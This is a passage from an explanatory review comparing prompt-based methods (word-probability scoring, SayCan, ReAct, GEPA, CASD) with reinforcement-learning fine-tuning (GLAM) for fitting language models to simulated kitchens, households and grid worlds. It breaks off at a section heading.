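# Prompting versus fine-tuning for fitting language models to embodied environments: cost, generality and reliability

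## What it means to fit a language model to an environment

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have also used these models to choose actions in embodied environments, which are simulated or physical settings where an agent observes, acts, and thereby changes what it observes next. Software describes the surroundings, such as a kitchen, to the model, the model proposes a next step, and a simulator or machine carries it out. The model has a good deal of general knowledge about things like salads and microwaves, but that knowledge may not match the particular environment. Two broad ways to improve the match are prompting, which changes the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, through further training.

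*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mismatch with a simulated kitchen that holds a tomato, a lettuce and an onion. The agent's job is to make a tomato and lettuce salad. A language model controlling the agent may try to fetch cucumber and pepper, which are reasonable salad ingredients but aren't in the kitchen. This is an invalid action, meaning that nothing in the environment corresponds to it. The model may also direct the agent to put the lettuce on a cutting board that already holds the tomato. The agent can attempt this, but a board in this kitchen holds only one item at a time. In this case the model is wrong about the dynamics, the rules by which an action changes the situation.

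An invalid action is much easier to catch than the lettuce mistake. A program can compare the proposed action with a list of what exists and reject the cucumber before anything happens. That check would miss the lettuce mistake, because putting the lettuce on the board is a good action at other moments. A successful run uses the kitchen's second board for the lettuce. Either someone who knows the one-item rule has to write it down for the model, or the model has to learn it from what happens. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, attributing unsuitable suggestions to a poor match between the model's common knowledge and an environment's components or dynamics.

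In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) explain why a model that has read thousands of recipes can still get this wrong. Learning to predict the next word gives it no direct incentive to finish a task, and it can't intervene in the world to find out what causes what or learn from the results of its attempts. They define functional grounding as the fit between a model's internal processing and the behaviour of something outside it, and this fit is always relative to a particular environment. The one-item board is a rule of a game, and a professional cook would get it wrong too. Even very good general knowledge is therefore not enough, and the model must somehow get some information about this particular kitchen.

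Tan and colleagues call this fit "alignment". In most writing about AI, including *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the word refers to human intentions and values. Alignment with an environment is the narrower matter of how well a model's assumptions about an environment match how that environment works. An agent could know a kitchen perfectly and still serve its owner a dish she is allergic to. The two kinds of alignment overlap, and Cao and colleagues list embodied environments among the sources of feedback that can train a model towards human aims. But the training loops differ, as Carta and colleagues explain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's preferences, the reward comes from a learned model of those preferences, and each new situation is just the text so far plus one more piece of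 a word. In a kitchen, the environment determines what happens next, by rules that the model does not have.

### The loop between model and environment

In one task from Tan and colleagues, an agent has to heat a pancake in VirtualHome, a simulated furnished house. It starts in the kitchen, with the pancake on the table. At each step the simulator produces an observation, a set of true-or-false values such as whether the agent sees the pancake and whether it is close to it. A script turns these values into a few English sentences, called the observation prompt. Each of the ten available actions has its own short phrase, called an action prompt, such as "grab the pancake". The model reads the text and selects an action. The simulator then executes the action and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. The software that passes information between the model and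 the simulator is called the harness.

A good run takes six actions: the agent walks to the pancake, grabs it, walks to the microwave, opens the door, puts the pancake in and closes the door. The reward is 0 until the door closes with the pancake inside, then 1. The attempt ends after 50 steps whether or not the agent has succeeded.

None of the ten actions switches the microwave on, so a model that sensibly tries to press the start button produces an invalid action. The task ends with the pancake still cold inside the closed microwave.

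The agent sees only the objects in the room where it stands. If it goes into the bedroom, its observation no longer includes the pancake or the microwave, and it must act on whatever else the prompt contains, such as the goal. This is called partial observability, and it is usually described formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state when the agent takes an action, a reward function R, an observation function that gives the agent its limited view of the state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less.

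An agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. For a language model, s is in practice the text the model receives, which includes the goal and what the agent can currently see but not the rest of the house. Carta and colleagues write the policy more strictly, as a function of an observation o and a goal g. A good policy has a high expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Tan and colleagues set γ to 0.95 for the pancake task. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a six-action run has a return of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, while a run that spends ten extra steps wandering has a return of 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. A success rate counts these two runs equally because both succeed, so it matters which measure a paper reports.

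In this notation, an invalid action lies outside A, and a wrong belief about dynamics is an error about T. To correct these errors, prompting changes the text given as s, while fine-tuning changes π so that the same text leads to a different choice.

### Prompting, training and a confusing term

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The prompt may contain a list of legal actions, a worked example, the rule about cutting boards, the output of a tool, or a report that the last action failed. A person can write it by hand, or a program can search for better wording, guided by the agent's recorded successes and failures, which is called prompt optimisation. The harness can also have the model score every action on a fixed list instead of writing one freely, which rules out actions that aren't on the list, such as any involving the cucumber.

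Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights using recorded examples of good behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with the action a competent agent took, and training makes the model more likely to produce that action in that situation. SFT therefore requires that someone or something can already do the task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples. The agent acts, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to reward more probable. The usual algorithm here is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. RL requires an environment where failure does little harm, since an untrained agent fails often. The agent must also sometimes succeed by chance. In the pancake task, an agent that never closes the door with the pancake inside receives no reward to learn from.

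Developers can also freeze the main weights and train a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. This reduces the number of weights to train, but the add-on still has to learn about the environment from examples or rewards.

In this literature, "prompt tuning" usually means training vectors that are added to the input, though it sounds like rewording a prompt by hand. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses the term for a method that places a few extra vectors in front of the input and adjusts them by gradient descent while the model stays frozen. These vectors are of the same kind the model uses to represent words, but they need not correspond to any words after training, and Lester and colleagues could mostly not interpret theirs. For a model with 11 billion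 weights, a prompt of five such vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. The paper calls writing the prompt in ordinary language "prompt design". *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, calls trained prompts "soft" and written ones "hard".

Tan and colleagues use "prompt tuning" to mean trained vectors (soft prompts) in their review of earlier work, but an untrained model with hand-written prompts in their results. A reader who has the usual meaning in mind will conclude from their comparison that RL outperformed soft prompts, which they didn't test. Soft prompts belong with the trained add-ons, because gradient descent produces them.

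### Three layers of control

Besides choosing among ten phrases, a household robot must find the microwave and grip its handle. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that handles these jobs with separate components. A text agent, the "brain", chooses the next step. A "vision" component finds objects in the camera image and reports them in a sentence. A "body" component converts the chosen step into small movements.

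Their results suggest how much the division matters. In a text-only version of the household, the best agents completed 35% of tasks in rooms that were absent from training. In the visual version, where the same agents relied on a real object detector and a path planner, they completed 10%. With perfect detection and a controller that teleported the agent to its destination, they completed 26%. The agent is small and dates from 2020, so the absolute numbers are long out of date, but perfect detection and movement recovered 16 of the 25 percentage points lost between text and images. Better advice about which step to take next would have done little to help when the detector missed an object.

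So it matters which layer a setting tests. Most experiments that directly compare prompting with training test the choice of steps, and five settings recur among them.

The salad task takes place in Overcooked, a kitchen on a 7×7 grid. The agent sees a 5×5 square around itself and issues commands such as "chop" or "get tomato", while scripts control its movement. The agent gets small rewards for chopping the right ingredient and a large one for delivering the right dish.

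Besides the pancake task, VirtualHome has a second task in which the agent must carry chips and milk to the living room, turn on the television and sit on the sofa. The agent cannot turn on the television with both hands full, so it has to discover that it must put something down first.

In BabyAI-Text, introduced by Carta and colleagues, an agent acts in a grid using six commands (turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop, toggle) and reads descriptions such as "You see a purple box 2 steps left". Common sense helps little there, and the agent has to explore a lot. TWC, a set of text games about tidying a house, depends much more on common sense and requires much less exploration. As Aissi and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a description of the scene and a list of plausible actions, and it must put misplaced objects where they belong.

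Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld, a simulated household with six types of task in 120 rooms and matching text and visual versions. In a typical recent use, *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the model a prompt that names ten permitted skills. When an action fails, the environment returns only "Nothing happens", so the agent isn't told why the action failed. Shridhar and colleagues noticed that agents that always take their most probable action tend to repeat a failed one indefinitely.

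Locating things is especially important in R2R-CE, a navigation benchmark set in 3D scans of real homes. The agent follows written directions, such as to walk down a hallway along the banister and through the door by the staircase. In an earlier version, it moved between fixed viewpoints, four to six moves per route, and was told exactly where it was. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) removed both the ready-made map and the known position. The agent now moves forward 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees at a time, so an average route takes about 56 actions, and it can get stuck on furniture. Under the rules given in *Uni-NaVid* (2024), it succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the destination in at most 500 steps. The agent has to keep track of its own position over these small movements, which is a different skill from picking a direction from a short list of neighbouring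 viewpoints, the kind of choice that language models already handle in text.

The usual agent for moving a limb is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which has learned from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into motions. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 365 kitchen tasks for a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base, made up of 65 single skills and 300 sequences, along with 2,500 kitchens to train in. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a popular set of robot-arm tasks and alter the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. In one trial, they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene but kept the instruction to pick it up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual position and tried to grasp it there.

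As in the cucumber example, the action is aimed at something that is not there. But the VLA outputs a stream of motions, each of them legal, and never names the object it is reaching for, so a program has no sentence to check against a list. A remedy that works well on the choice of steps may therefore not apply here.

### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers hold roughly three positions. Some would leave the weights alone and work on the prompt and the harness, because they expect a capable model to act well enough when given a good description of the environment, some examples and accurate feedback. Others think a model gets the dynamics right only through training, either by practice in the environment or on records of someone else's practice. A third group sees no need to choose, and trains a small add-on to a frozen model, often with carefully written prompts as well. They disagree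 on four largely empirical questions: whether a stronger model makes training unnecessary, whether an agent's gains in one kitchen carry over to another kitchen or another task, how reliably the agent behaves when someone rewords the prompt or an action fails, and how much each approach costs to set up and to run at every step.

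## The case for changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

A language model's input is much easier to change than its weights. Anyone who can send text to a model can tell it that a cutting board holds one item, even if the model's maker keeps the weights private. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, add that prompting avoids the heavy computation of fine-tuning for each task, that a model can draw a lesson from a few attempts because it already handles language well, and that people can read the lesson afterwards. If the kitchen gets bigger boards, someone can delete the rule from the prompt, whereas removing it from a trained add-on with millions of weights would be much harder.

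Tan and colleagues argue mainly for training, but they also make a claim that supporters of prompting need. They observe that the wording of observations and actions strongly affects what the agent does, and they call prompt design "orthogonal" to fine-tuning as a way of fitting a model to an environment, meaning that a developer can change the prompt whether or not anyone trains the model. Wording matters so much because of how their software turns a model's predictions about words into a choice of action.

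### From word probabilities to a choice of action

Their model is LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023. Like other language models, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Tomato", for example, is two tokens, "tom" and "ato". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

To score an action, the harness attaches its action prompt to the end of the observation prompt and reads off the probability of each token in it. For an action a made up of tokens w₁ to w_N, the score is the product of these probabilities:

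P(a|s) = P(w₁|s) × P(w₂|s, w₁) × … × P(w_N|s, w₁, …, w_{N−1})

The observation prompt at the start of the tomato salad task mentions a cutting board and a tomato on the table and the agent's empty hands. It then gives the goal of serving a bowl of chopped tomato and ends with "you should first". The language model assigns the five tokens of "pick up the tomato" probabilities of 13.73%, 77.67%, 72.82%, 28.54% and 98.87%, which multiply to 0.0219. The product for "take the bowl" is 0.0177.

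These scores don't add up to 1, because the model could have continued the sentence in many other ways. A function called softmax, applied to the logarithms of the scores, turns them into a policy. It exponentiates each logarithm, which recovers the original score, and divides it by the sum of the scores for all available actions. This gives the tomato a probability of 55.24%.

This method puts long phrases at a disadvantage because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, however sensible the phrase is. The problem is serious in the tomato and lettuce salad task. When the agent is holding the unchopped tomato, a good next step is "put the tomato on the first cutting board", which has nine tokens and gets a share of 0.11%. "Serve the dish" has four tokens and gets 49%, although there is no dish to serve yet.

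Tan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the log of the score by the phrase's length before applying softmax. This amounts to replacing the product with a geometric mean, a kind of average probability per token or per word. With word normalisation, the four words of "pick up the tomato" average 0.385 (the fourth root of 0.0219) and the three words of "take the bowl" average 0.261. The table gives the resulting policies for this first step.

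| Action prompt | Score | Share, uncorrected | Share, corrected by tokens | Share, corrected by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the tomato | 0.0219 | 55.24% | 48.34% | 49.61% |
| take the bowl | 0.0177 | 44.66% | 37.87% | 33.61% |
| walk to the cutting board | 0.00003 | 0.09% | 13.33% | 16.56% |
| serve nothing | near 0 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| chop nothing | near 0 | 0.00% | 0.31% | 0.02% |

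They prefer counting words because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict. "Chop" consists of "ch" and "op", and once the model has "ch", the probability of "op" is usually above 90%. Counting "op" as a full step raises the phrase's score for a piece that was nearly certain.

At this step the correction does some harm, because it raises the share of walking to the cutting board with empty hands, which achieves nothing, from under 0.1% to about one in six. The correction helps when the right action has a long name. In the lettuce example, word normalisation raises the share of the first cutting board from 0.11% to 20.12% and cuts that of serving from 49% to 12.11%.

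### Wording that moves the policy

Tan and colleagues give four principles for writing prompts, all of which follow from this way of scoring. The model scores how well an action phrase continues the observation prompt, so the prompt should lead straight into the action. This is why their prompts end with words like "you should" or "the next step is to".

Action prompts should also keep their articles. "Pick up tomato" is rare in the well-edited text the model learned from, and the model gives "tomato" a very low probability after "pick up".

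The observation prompt should name the objects of the actions the designer wants, because language models tend to repeat words from the prompt. At the start of the tomato task the bowl is out of sight, so the prompt mentions it in the goal. The same tendency can make unwanted objects more likely. The lettuce task includes an onion that no recipe needs. While the description mentions the onion, the first token of "onion" has a probability of 4.68% after "pick up the". Two steps later, when the description no longer mentions it, the probability is 0.01%.

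Finally, the same action can have different names in different situations. The game has one command for going to the cutting board, which the script calls "walk to the cutting board" when the agent's hands are empty and "put the tomato on the cutting board" when the agent is holding the tomato. With the second name, the command's word-normalised share rises from 16.56% to 56.71%.

The new name accounts for only part of that increase, because the observation changed too. It now mentions a tomato in the agent's hand, which makes going to the board more sensible. Tan and colleagues don't report how the old name would have scored in the new situation. But the probability of "walk" as the first word stays below 0.4% in every salad situation for which they give figures, while the probability of "put" is 11.44% here. So the wording probably explains much of the increase.

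A wording that helps at one moment can get in the way later. In the lettuce task, Tan and colleagues wrote "take the empty bowl" instead of "take the bowl" to discourage the agent from picking up the bowl too early. "Empty" has a probability of only 0.14% at that point, so the wording has its intended effect. Six steps later, the agent has chopped both vegetables and needs the bowl, but "empty" is still very unlikely. The probability of taking the bowl is then 0.54% without a length correction and 7.01% with word normalisation.

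### How separate the two routes are

Prompts and weight updates both affect the model's output probabilities, even though a developer can change either one alone. Tan and colleagues start their LoRA add-on at zero, so when training begins the model behaves exactly as it would without the add-on. RL therefore starts from the prompted policy. The agent learns only from the actions it takes, and at first the prompt largely determines which ones those are.

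The shortest route to a tomato salad takes six actions, and in their tables the word-normalised shares of the right action at each step are 49.61%, 56.71%, 26.27%, 37.31%, 25.26% and 15.19%. The product of these shares is about 0.1%, or roughly one success in 950 attempts. The untrained agent actually finishes 36% of its salads, because it has up to 200 time steps and can wander and recover from mistakes. Still, a few action phrases that happen to get low shares would make the first successes, which RL depends on, much rarer.

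Poor wording can also teach the agent the wrong lesson. When the agent is carrying a raw tomato and the harness doesn't normalise for length, "serve the dish" gets 31.29% of the probability. Serving the wrong thing brings a penalty of 0.1 points, and Tan and colleagues warn that an agent that does this several times may learn to avoid the situation by refusing to pick up the tomato. Their trained agents finished 67% of tomato salads on average without normalisation, against 100% with it. It is fair to call prompting and fine-tuning "orthogonal", but the prompt still matters once training begins.

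Another complication is that the untrained agent relies on a programmer's knowledge of the kitchen as well as on the language model. When there is nothing to chop, the script gives the model the option "chop nothing", which has a probability near zero. Once a raw tomato is on the board, the option becomes "chop the tomato". The programmer knew that chopping requires an ingredient on the board, and the script supplies this knowledge to the model at every step. Tan and colleagues say they chose the word "nothing" to make these actions less likely.

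Passing on what people already know is much of the point of a prompt, so relying on that knowledge doesn't count against prompting. It does make results harder to compare, because two agents with the same model may have received very different amounts of help. Tan and colleagues gave their agent too little help in one respect, since none of the ten observation prompts they print for the lettuce task includes the rule that a board holds only one item. The untrained agent never finished that task, which is evidence about a small model that has to guess the rule, but leaves open how a model would do if given it. LLaMA-7B might well have ignored the rule, since Tan and colleagues report that most models of the time, especially those under 65 billion weights, couldn't reliably follow stated restrictions on their actions.

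### Estimates of what the robot can do

A fixed list of actions keeps the model from choosing anything outside the list, but it doesn't tell the model which actions are possible at the moment. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) supply this information with a method called SayCan, which they tested on a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. They wanted to prevent the model from, for example, offering to vacuum up a spilled drink when the robot has no vacuum cleaner.

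The robot has a set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For each skill, the language model gives the probability of the description as the next step for the user's instruction, using the same kind of scoring as above. A second network uses the camera image to estimate the skill's affordance, which is the probability that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest result. The harness then adds that skill's description to the prompt and repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

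Suppose a user asks for an apple and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.4 and "find an apple" 0.3. If the affordances are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.02 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple first.

The affordances come from networks that Ahn and colleagues trained with RL to predict the return of each skill, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If there is no discount for delay, the expected return is the probability of success. SayCan therefore leaves the language model's weights alone but depends on other networks that had to be trained. Over 101 instructions, raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, against 67% when the robot used the language score alone, without these networks. For instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as putting down a can it might or might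 not already be holding, the figures were 64% and 18%.

This matters for interpreting Tan and colleagues' results because they describe their untrained agent as similar to SayCan. But they set every affordance to 1, so multiplying by it has no effect, and their agent lacks the part of SayCan that connects the language model to the room.

### Feedback in the prompt

One weakness of SayCan is that its prompt lists the skills the robot has attempted but not whether they worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still includes picking it up as a completed step. The affordances may reflect the failure, but the language model plans without that information.

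The obvious remedy is to put the results into the prompt. In ReAct, a method from Shunyu Yao and colleagues, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, and the environment's response is added to the prompt before the next round. In the pancake task, the model might write that it has to be near the microwave to open it, walk there, read that the microwave is now close, and then open the door. The reasoning stays in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out its plan again at every step.

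Reflexion, from Noah Shinn and colleagues, does something similar between attempts. As Shalev and colleagues describe it, after the agent fails at a task, a language model writes an analysis of what the agent did and how the environment responded, and this analysis goes into the prompt for the next attempt. If the agent reached the television with both hands full and couldn't switch it on, the model might write that the agent should first put the chips on the coffee table. This resembles RL in that the outcome of each trial leads to an adjustment, but here the adjustment is text added to the prompt.

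Shalev and colleagues point out two limits of this approach. Each lesson is tied to one task, so the agent has to start again on the next one even if the same advice would apply. The agent also needs a second try at exactly the same task, which is often impossible, for example when a cook has ruined the only lettuce. In their own system, a model writes advice for tasks the agent hasn't seen yet, though they train that model with RL.

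### Programs in place of single steps

A model can also write a program for the robot. Jacky Liang and colleagues introduced this method as Code as Policies, and *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines it in detail. The model receives a description of the functions it may call, some for perceiving objects and some for moving the arm, and writes code that combines them. A program can contain loops and conditions, so a single answer can cover every block on a table or include a fallback for when the camera finds nothing.

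How well this works depends on how much of the task the human-written functions already do. Fu and colleagues note that earlier systems relied on commands such as one that stacks a list of objects in order, which leaves the model little to do beyond naming the objects. They tested 12 models on seven tasks, varying how much the functions did. In the easiest version, one call handled a whole operation and the simulator supplied exact object positions. In the hardest version, the model had to find the object in the image, work out where to grip it, and call a solver that calculates the joint angles for a given hand position. Success fell steadily as the researchers removed this help. With one attempt at the hardest version, none of the models, the newest from late 2025, matched scripts that the researchers had written and debugged.

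Like the script in the salad kitchen, the ready-made functions contain a designer's knowledge of the task, so a high score may be due as much to the designer as to the model.

Feedback made up for much of what models lost without the ready-made functions. Most models did better when they could read their program's output and error messages and then write more code. Adding raw camera images to that feedback made them do worse. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models have had little training in reasoning about code and pictures of physical tasks together. Having a separate vision-language model describe in writing what had changed in the scene helped a lot more. With these descriptions and some examples of how to use the functions, models working with the basic functions did better than models that had the ready-made ones but only one attempt.

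### Letting the model run the loop

SayCan's harness runs a fixed loop of looking, scoring and acting. Some recent harnesses let the model decide the order of these steps instead. Chen, Luo and Meng (2025), in *LEO-RobotAgent*, describe a deliberately simple one for drones, robot arms and wheeled robots. The designer registers a set of tools, such as flying to a point or detecting objects in the camera image, each with a name and a description of its inputs and outputs. At each step the model writes a short message with its reasoning, then the name of one tool and its input. The message must come first so that the reasoning can influence the choice of tool. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the history.

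Perception is one of the model's tools, so the model decides when to look. It stops when it judges the task complete or can't go on, and a person can interrupt with a correction at any time. The harness uses no affordances or scored list of actions, and it relies on the model to detect errors from the results.

With so little structure around the model, a few lines of prompt can have a large effect. Chen and colleagues had a simulated drone search a room for as many objects as it could find. Given only the task, the model often flew the drone to the edge of the room and pointed the camera at the wall, scoring about 7 out of 20. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the score to about 17, though the drone copied the example's flight pattern closely and missed details in the corners. Instructions to reason step by step produced more varied search paths and a similar score. They ran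 each version only ten times, so the small differences between the better prompts mean little, but the gap between 7 and 17 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Searching for a better prompt

All of these methods still need someone to write the instructions, whereas prompt optimisation uses a program to write them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that this can make better use of experience than RL. An RL algorithm typically reduces each attempt to a single number, the reward. The record of the same attempt contains the model's reasoning, its actions and any error messages, and another language model can read that record and suggest what went wrong.

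GEPA begins with a simple prompt and a set of training tasks, which it divides into two parts. One part supplies feedback for writing new prompts and the other is for comparing them. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the original.
2. It runs the agent with this prompt on a few of the feedback tasks, and records what the agent did, the score, and any comments from the software that does the scoring.
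3. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The agent tries the same few tasks with the revised prompt. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If the score does improve, GEPA tests the revision on all the comparison tasks and adds it to the pool.

When GEPA has used all its allotted attempts, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison tasks. If an agent has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

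In step 1, GEPA chooses from the prompts that are best on at least one task, leaving out any prompt that another matches on every task and beats on at least one. Always revising the best prompt so far tends to get stuck because the search keeps refining one idea. Suppose prompt A finishes seven of ten tasks, prompt B finishes five, including the three that A fails, and prompt C finishes four that A also finishes. GEPA drops C, then picks A with probability 7/12 and B with probability 5/12, so what B contains about the three tasks A fails may carry over into later prompts. On four benchmarks with a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

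Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. Over six benchmarks, GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average and used far fewer attempts, although GRPO scored higher on a set of competition mathematics problems. The prompts GEPA wrote for one model also worked on another. A LoRA add-on can't be transferred this way because its matrices fit the weights of one particular model. The benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics, following instructions and similar work, but none involves an environment with rooms and objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about kitchens.

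*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) applies this type of search in a more embodied setting, BabyAI, the grid world behind BabyAI-Text. The agent has two parts with separate prompts, one that describes the situation and one that chooses the action. After a batch of episodes, a language model lists problems, worst first, and attributes each to one of the prompts. Another call rewrites that prompt. The new version has to beat the old one on the current batch and then on a separate fixed set of episodes, which makes it less likely that a prompt is accepted because of a lucky run.

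On a task that requires placing one object next to another, the best version of Fernandes and colleagues' agent succeeded 72.5% of the time, while a standard agent with the same model never succeeded. Part of the improvement may come from splitting the agent in two. The researchers also give the models that analyse and rewrite the prompts a description of the world's physics, including how the agent can move, but withhold it from the agent itself. The agent's knowledge of the rules may therefore come from the designers through the rewritten prompts, and it's difficult to tell how much of that knowledge came from the episodes.

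### One pass over the records

A search like GEPA's looks at a few attempts at a time and tests every revision in the environment. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a method that does neither, called Coding-Agent Skill Distillation (CASD). It starts with a folder of records that the agent produced with its original prompt. An ordinary coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives the folder and a paragraph of instructions to write a file of rules that would make a future agent more accurate and efficient. The coding agent chooses how to do this. The file, usually 5 to 8 kilobytes of text, becomes the new prompt without being tested against alternatives. Each file costs about $1.60 to produce.

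Singh and colleagues logged 24 of these runs to see what the coding agent did. It first explored the folder, then wrote programs to compute statistics across all the records, such as success rates, attempt lengths and how often each tool was used. It used these statistics to pick out particular attempts to read, then went back to computing more. It wrote the file last.

Counting across many attempts reveals patterns that nobody would notice in three or four. In one set of customer-service records, 123 of 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact repeats. In another, some customers had no phone service because of an unpaid bill, but none of the recorded attempts used the payment function. A single failed attempt gives little hint of this problem because the record doesn't show the missing step. The coding agent found the omission and wrote a rule about it, but GEPA did not.

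ALFWorld is the only embodied benchmark among the four that Singh and colleagues used. On 50 held-out ALFWorld games, the CASD prompts raised a small commercial model from 56.7% to 83.3%, compared with 74% for GEPA. The same model with its original prompt and its reasoning mode turned on reached 71.3%. They take this to mean that much of what a model works out anew in each episode is a stable rule that someone could write down once. That seems plausible for household tasks, where an agent always has to open a cabinet before looking inside.

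The comparison with GEPA needs some care because Singh and colleagues limited it to 120 scored attempts, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' own runs used between roughly 1,800 and 7,000. When Singh and colleagues doubled the limit on one benchmark, GEPA returned exactly the same prompt. This suggests that a little more searching wouldn't have helped there, but it doesn't show what a budget fifteen times larger would do. When they gave the search methods extra data for testing prompts, one or another of them came out ahead on each of the three non-household benchmarks.

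With 50 test tasks, a success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a prompt search such as GEPA can easily keep a revision that scored well by luck. On the phone-service benchmark, GEPA's final prompt did slightly worse than the original. CASD avoids this kind of error because it doesn't measure performance after writing the file, but that also means it can't detect when a file has made the agent worse. A developer could check by trying the file on some spare tasks before using it.

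### What a prompt cannot supply

Every rule in a prompt has to come from someone's knowledge or from records. If nobody knows that a board holds only one item, and no record contains an attempt to put down a second, rewording the prompt won't supply that rule. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CASD, which can't discover behaviour that is missing from its records and may have little to work with if they contain no failures.

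RL has a version of the same problem. But RL and GEPA both collect new attempts as they go, so the problem most affects methods that work from a fixed set of records. RL and GEPA differ when the feedback is as uninformative as ALFWorld's "Nothing happens". A model that reflects on this has to guess why the action failed and may write down a false rule. RL doesn't need the reason, because it can make an action less likely in situations where it hasn't worked.

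Physical skill is even harder to put into words. Ahn and colleagues added drawers to SayCan by giving the language model descriptions of the new skills and an example, along with the matching affordances. The plans were right for all 21 requests, such as restocking the drawer with drinks, so a better prompt could not have improved them. But the robot completed 33% of the requests, because it couldn't reliably carry out the chain of movements. Chen and colleagues' real drone also failed some trials because it couldn't hover precisely enough above a bin, even though the model had chosen sensible steps.

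Writing code partly gets around this limitation. A model that can call a motion planner and a solver for joint angles can produce movements that nobody programmed in advance, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that it can correct many of its own failed grasps. But the planner and solver already contain a good deal of skill, and they suit some tasks better than others. Fu and colleagues credit trained vision-language-action models with the impressive results on tasks that involve constant contact with soft objects, such as folding a shirt.

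## The case for training the model in the environment

Supporters of training want the model to learn an environment's rules by acting in it and having its weights updated based on the results. For example, a few failed attempts to put a second item on a cutting board can teach it that the board holds only one. The rule is then stored in the weights, so nobody has to write it into the prompt. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as "internalizing agent capabilities into the model".

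### What GLAM learned by acting

Carta and colleagues were among the first to test the idea on a language model, with a method called GLAM. They trained Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million weights, in the grid world of BabyAI-Text. Its prompt contained the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. GLAM scores each command by the probability of its tokens, much as Tan and colleagues' software does, samples one from the resulting policy, and uses PPO to update the model's weights. The tasks ranged from walking to an object to finding the key that matched a locked door, always in a room with eight irrelevant objects.

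The agent succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. To test how much this depended on what Flan-T5 already knew, Carta and colleagues trained the same network without its pretraining, except for its numerical representations of words. That version still succeeded less than 20% of the time after 1.5 million steps. An agent that received the grid as symbols, which are easier to learn from than sentences, almost reached 40%. So practice worked well here because the model already understood phrases like "2 steps left" and avoided the very slow process of learning the language and the task together.

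Carta and colleagues then changed the words to find out what the agent had learned. Unfamiliar nouns made no difference, and invented objects such as a "faze dax" lowered success by only 13%, which suggests that the agent had learned how descriptions of position relate to movement. But what it had learned about moving was closely tied to the English commands it had practised with. When they renamed the commands, for example from "go forward" to "move ahead", success fell by 87%, to 12%. In French, the agent completed 2% of the simplest navigation tasks, compared with 30% for random actions.

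They also compared practice with imitation. One copy of the model practised a navigation task for 400,000 steps, while another learned from 400,000 recorded steps of a scripted bot that always succeeds. The copy that practised reached 82%, and the one that imitated the bot reached 73%. The lead is modest, given the 7-point uncertainty in the second figure, but it is striking that the model did worse by copying the bot than by learning from its own flawed attempts. A likely reason is that the bot makes no mistakes, so its records contain little about recovering from them.

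### From a reward to a change in the weights

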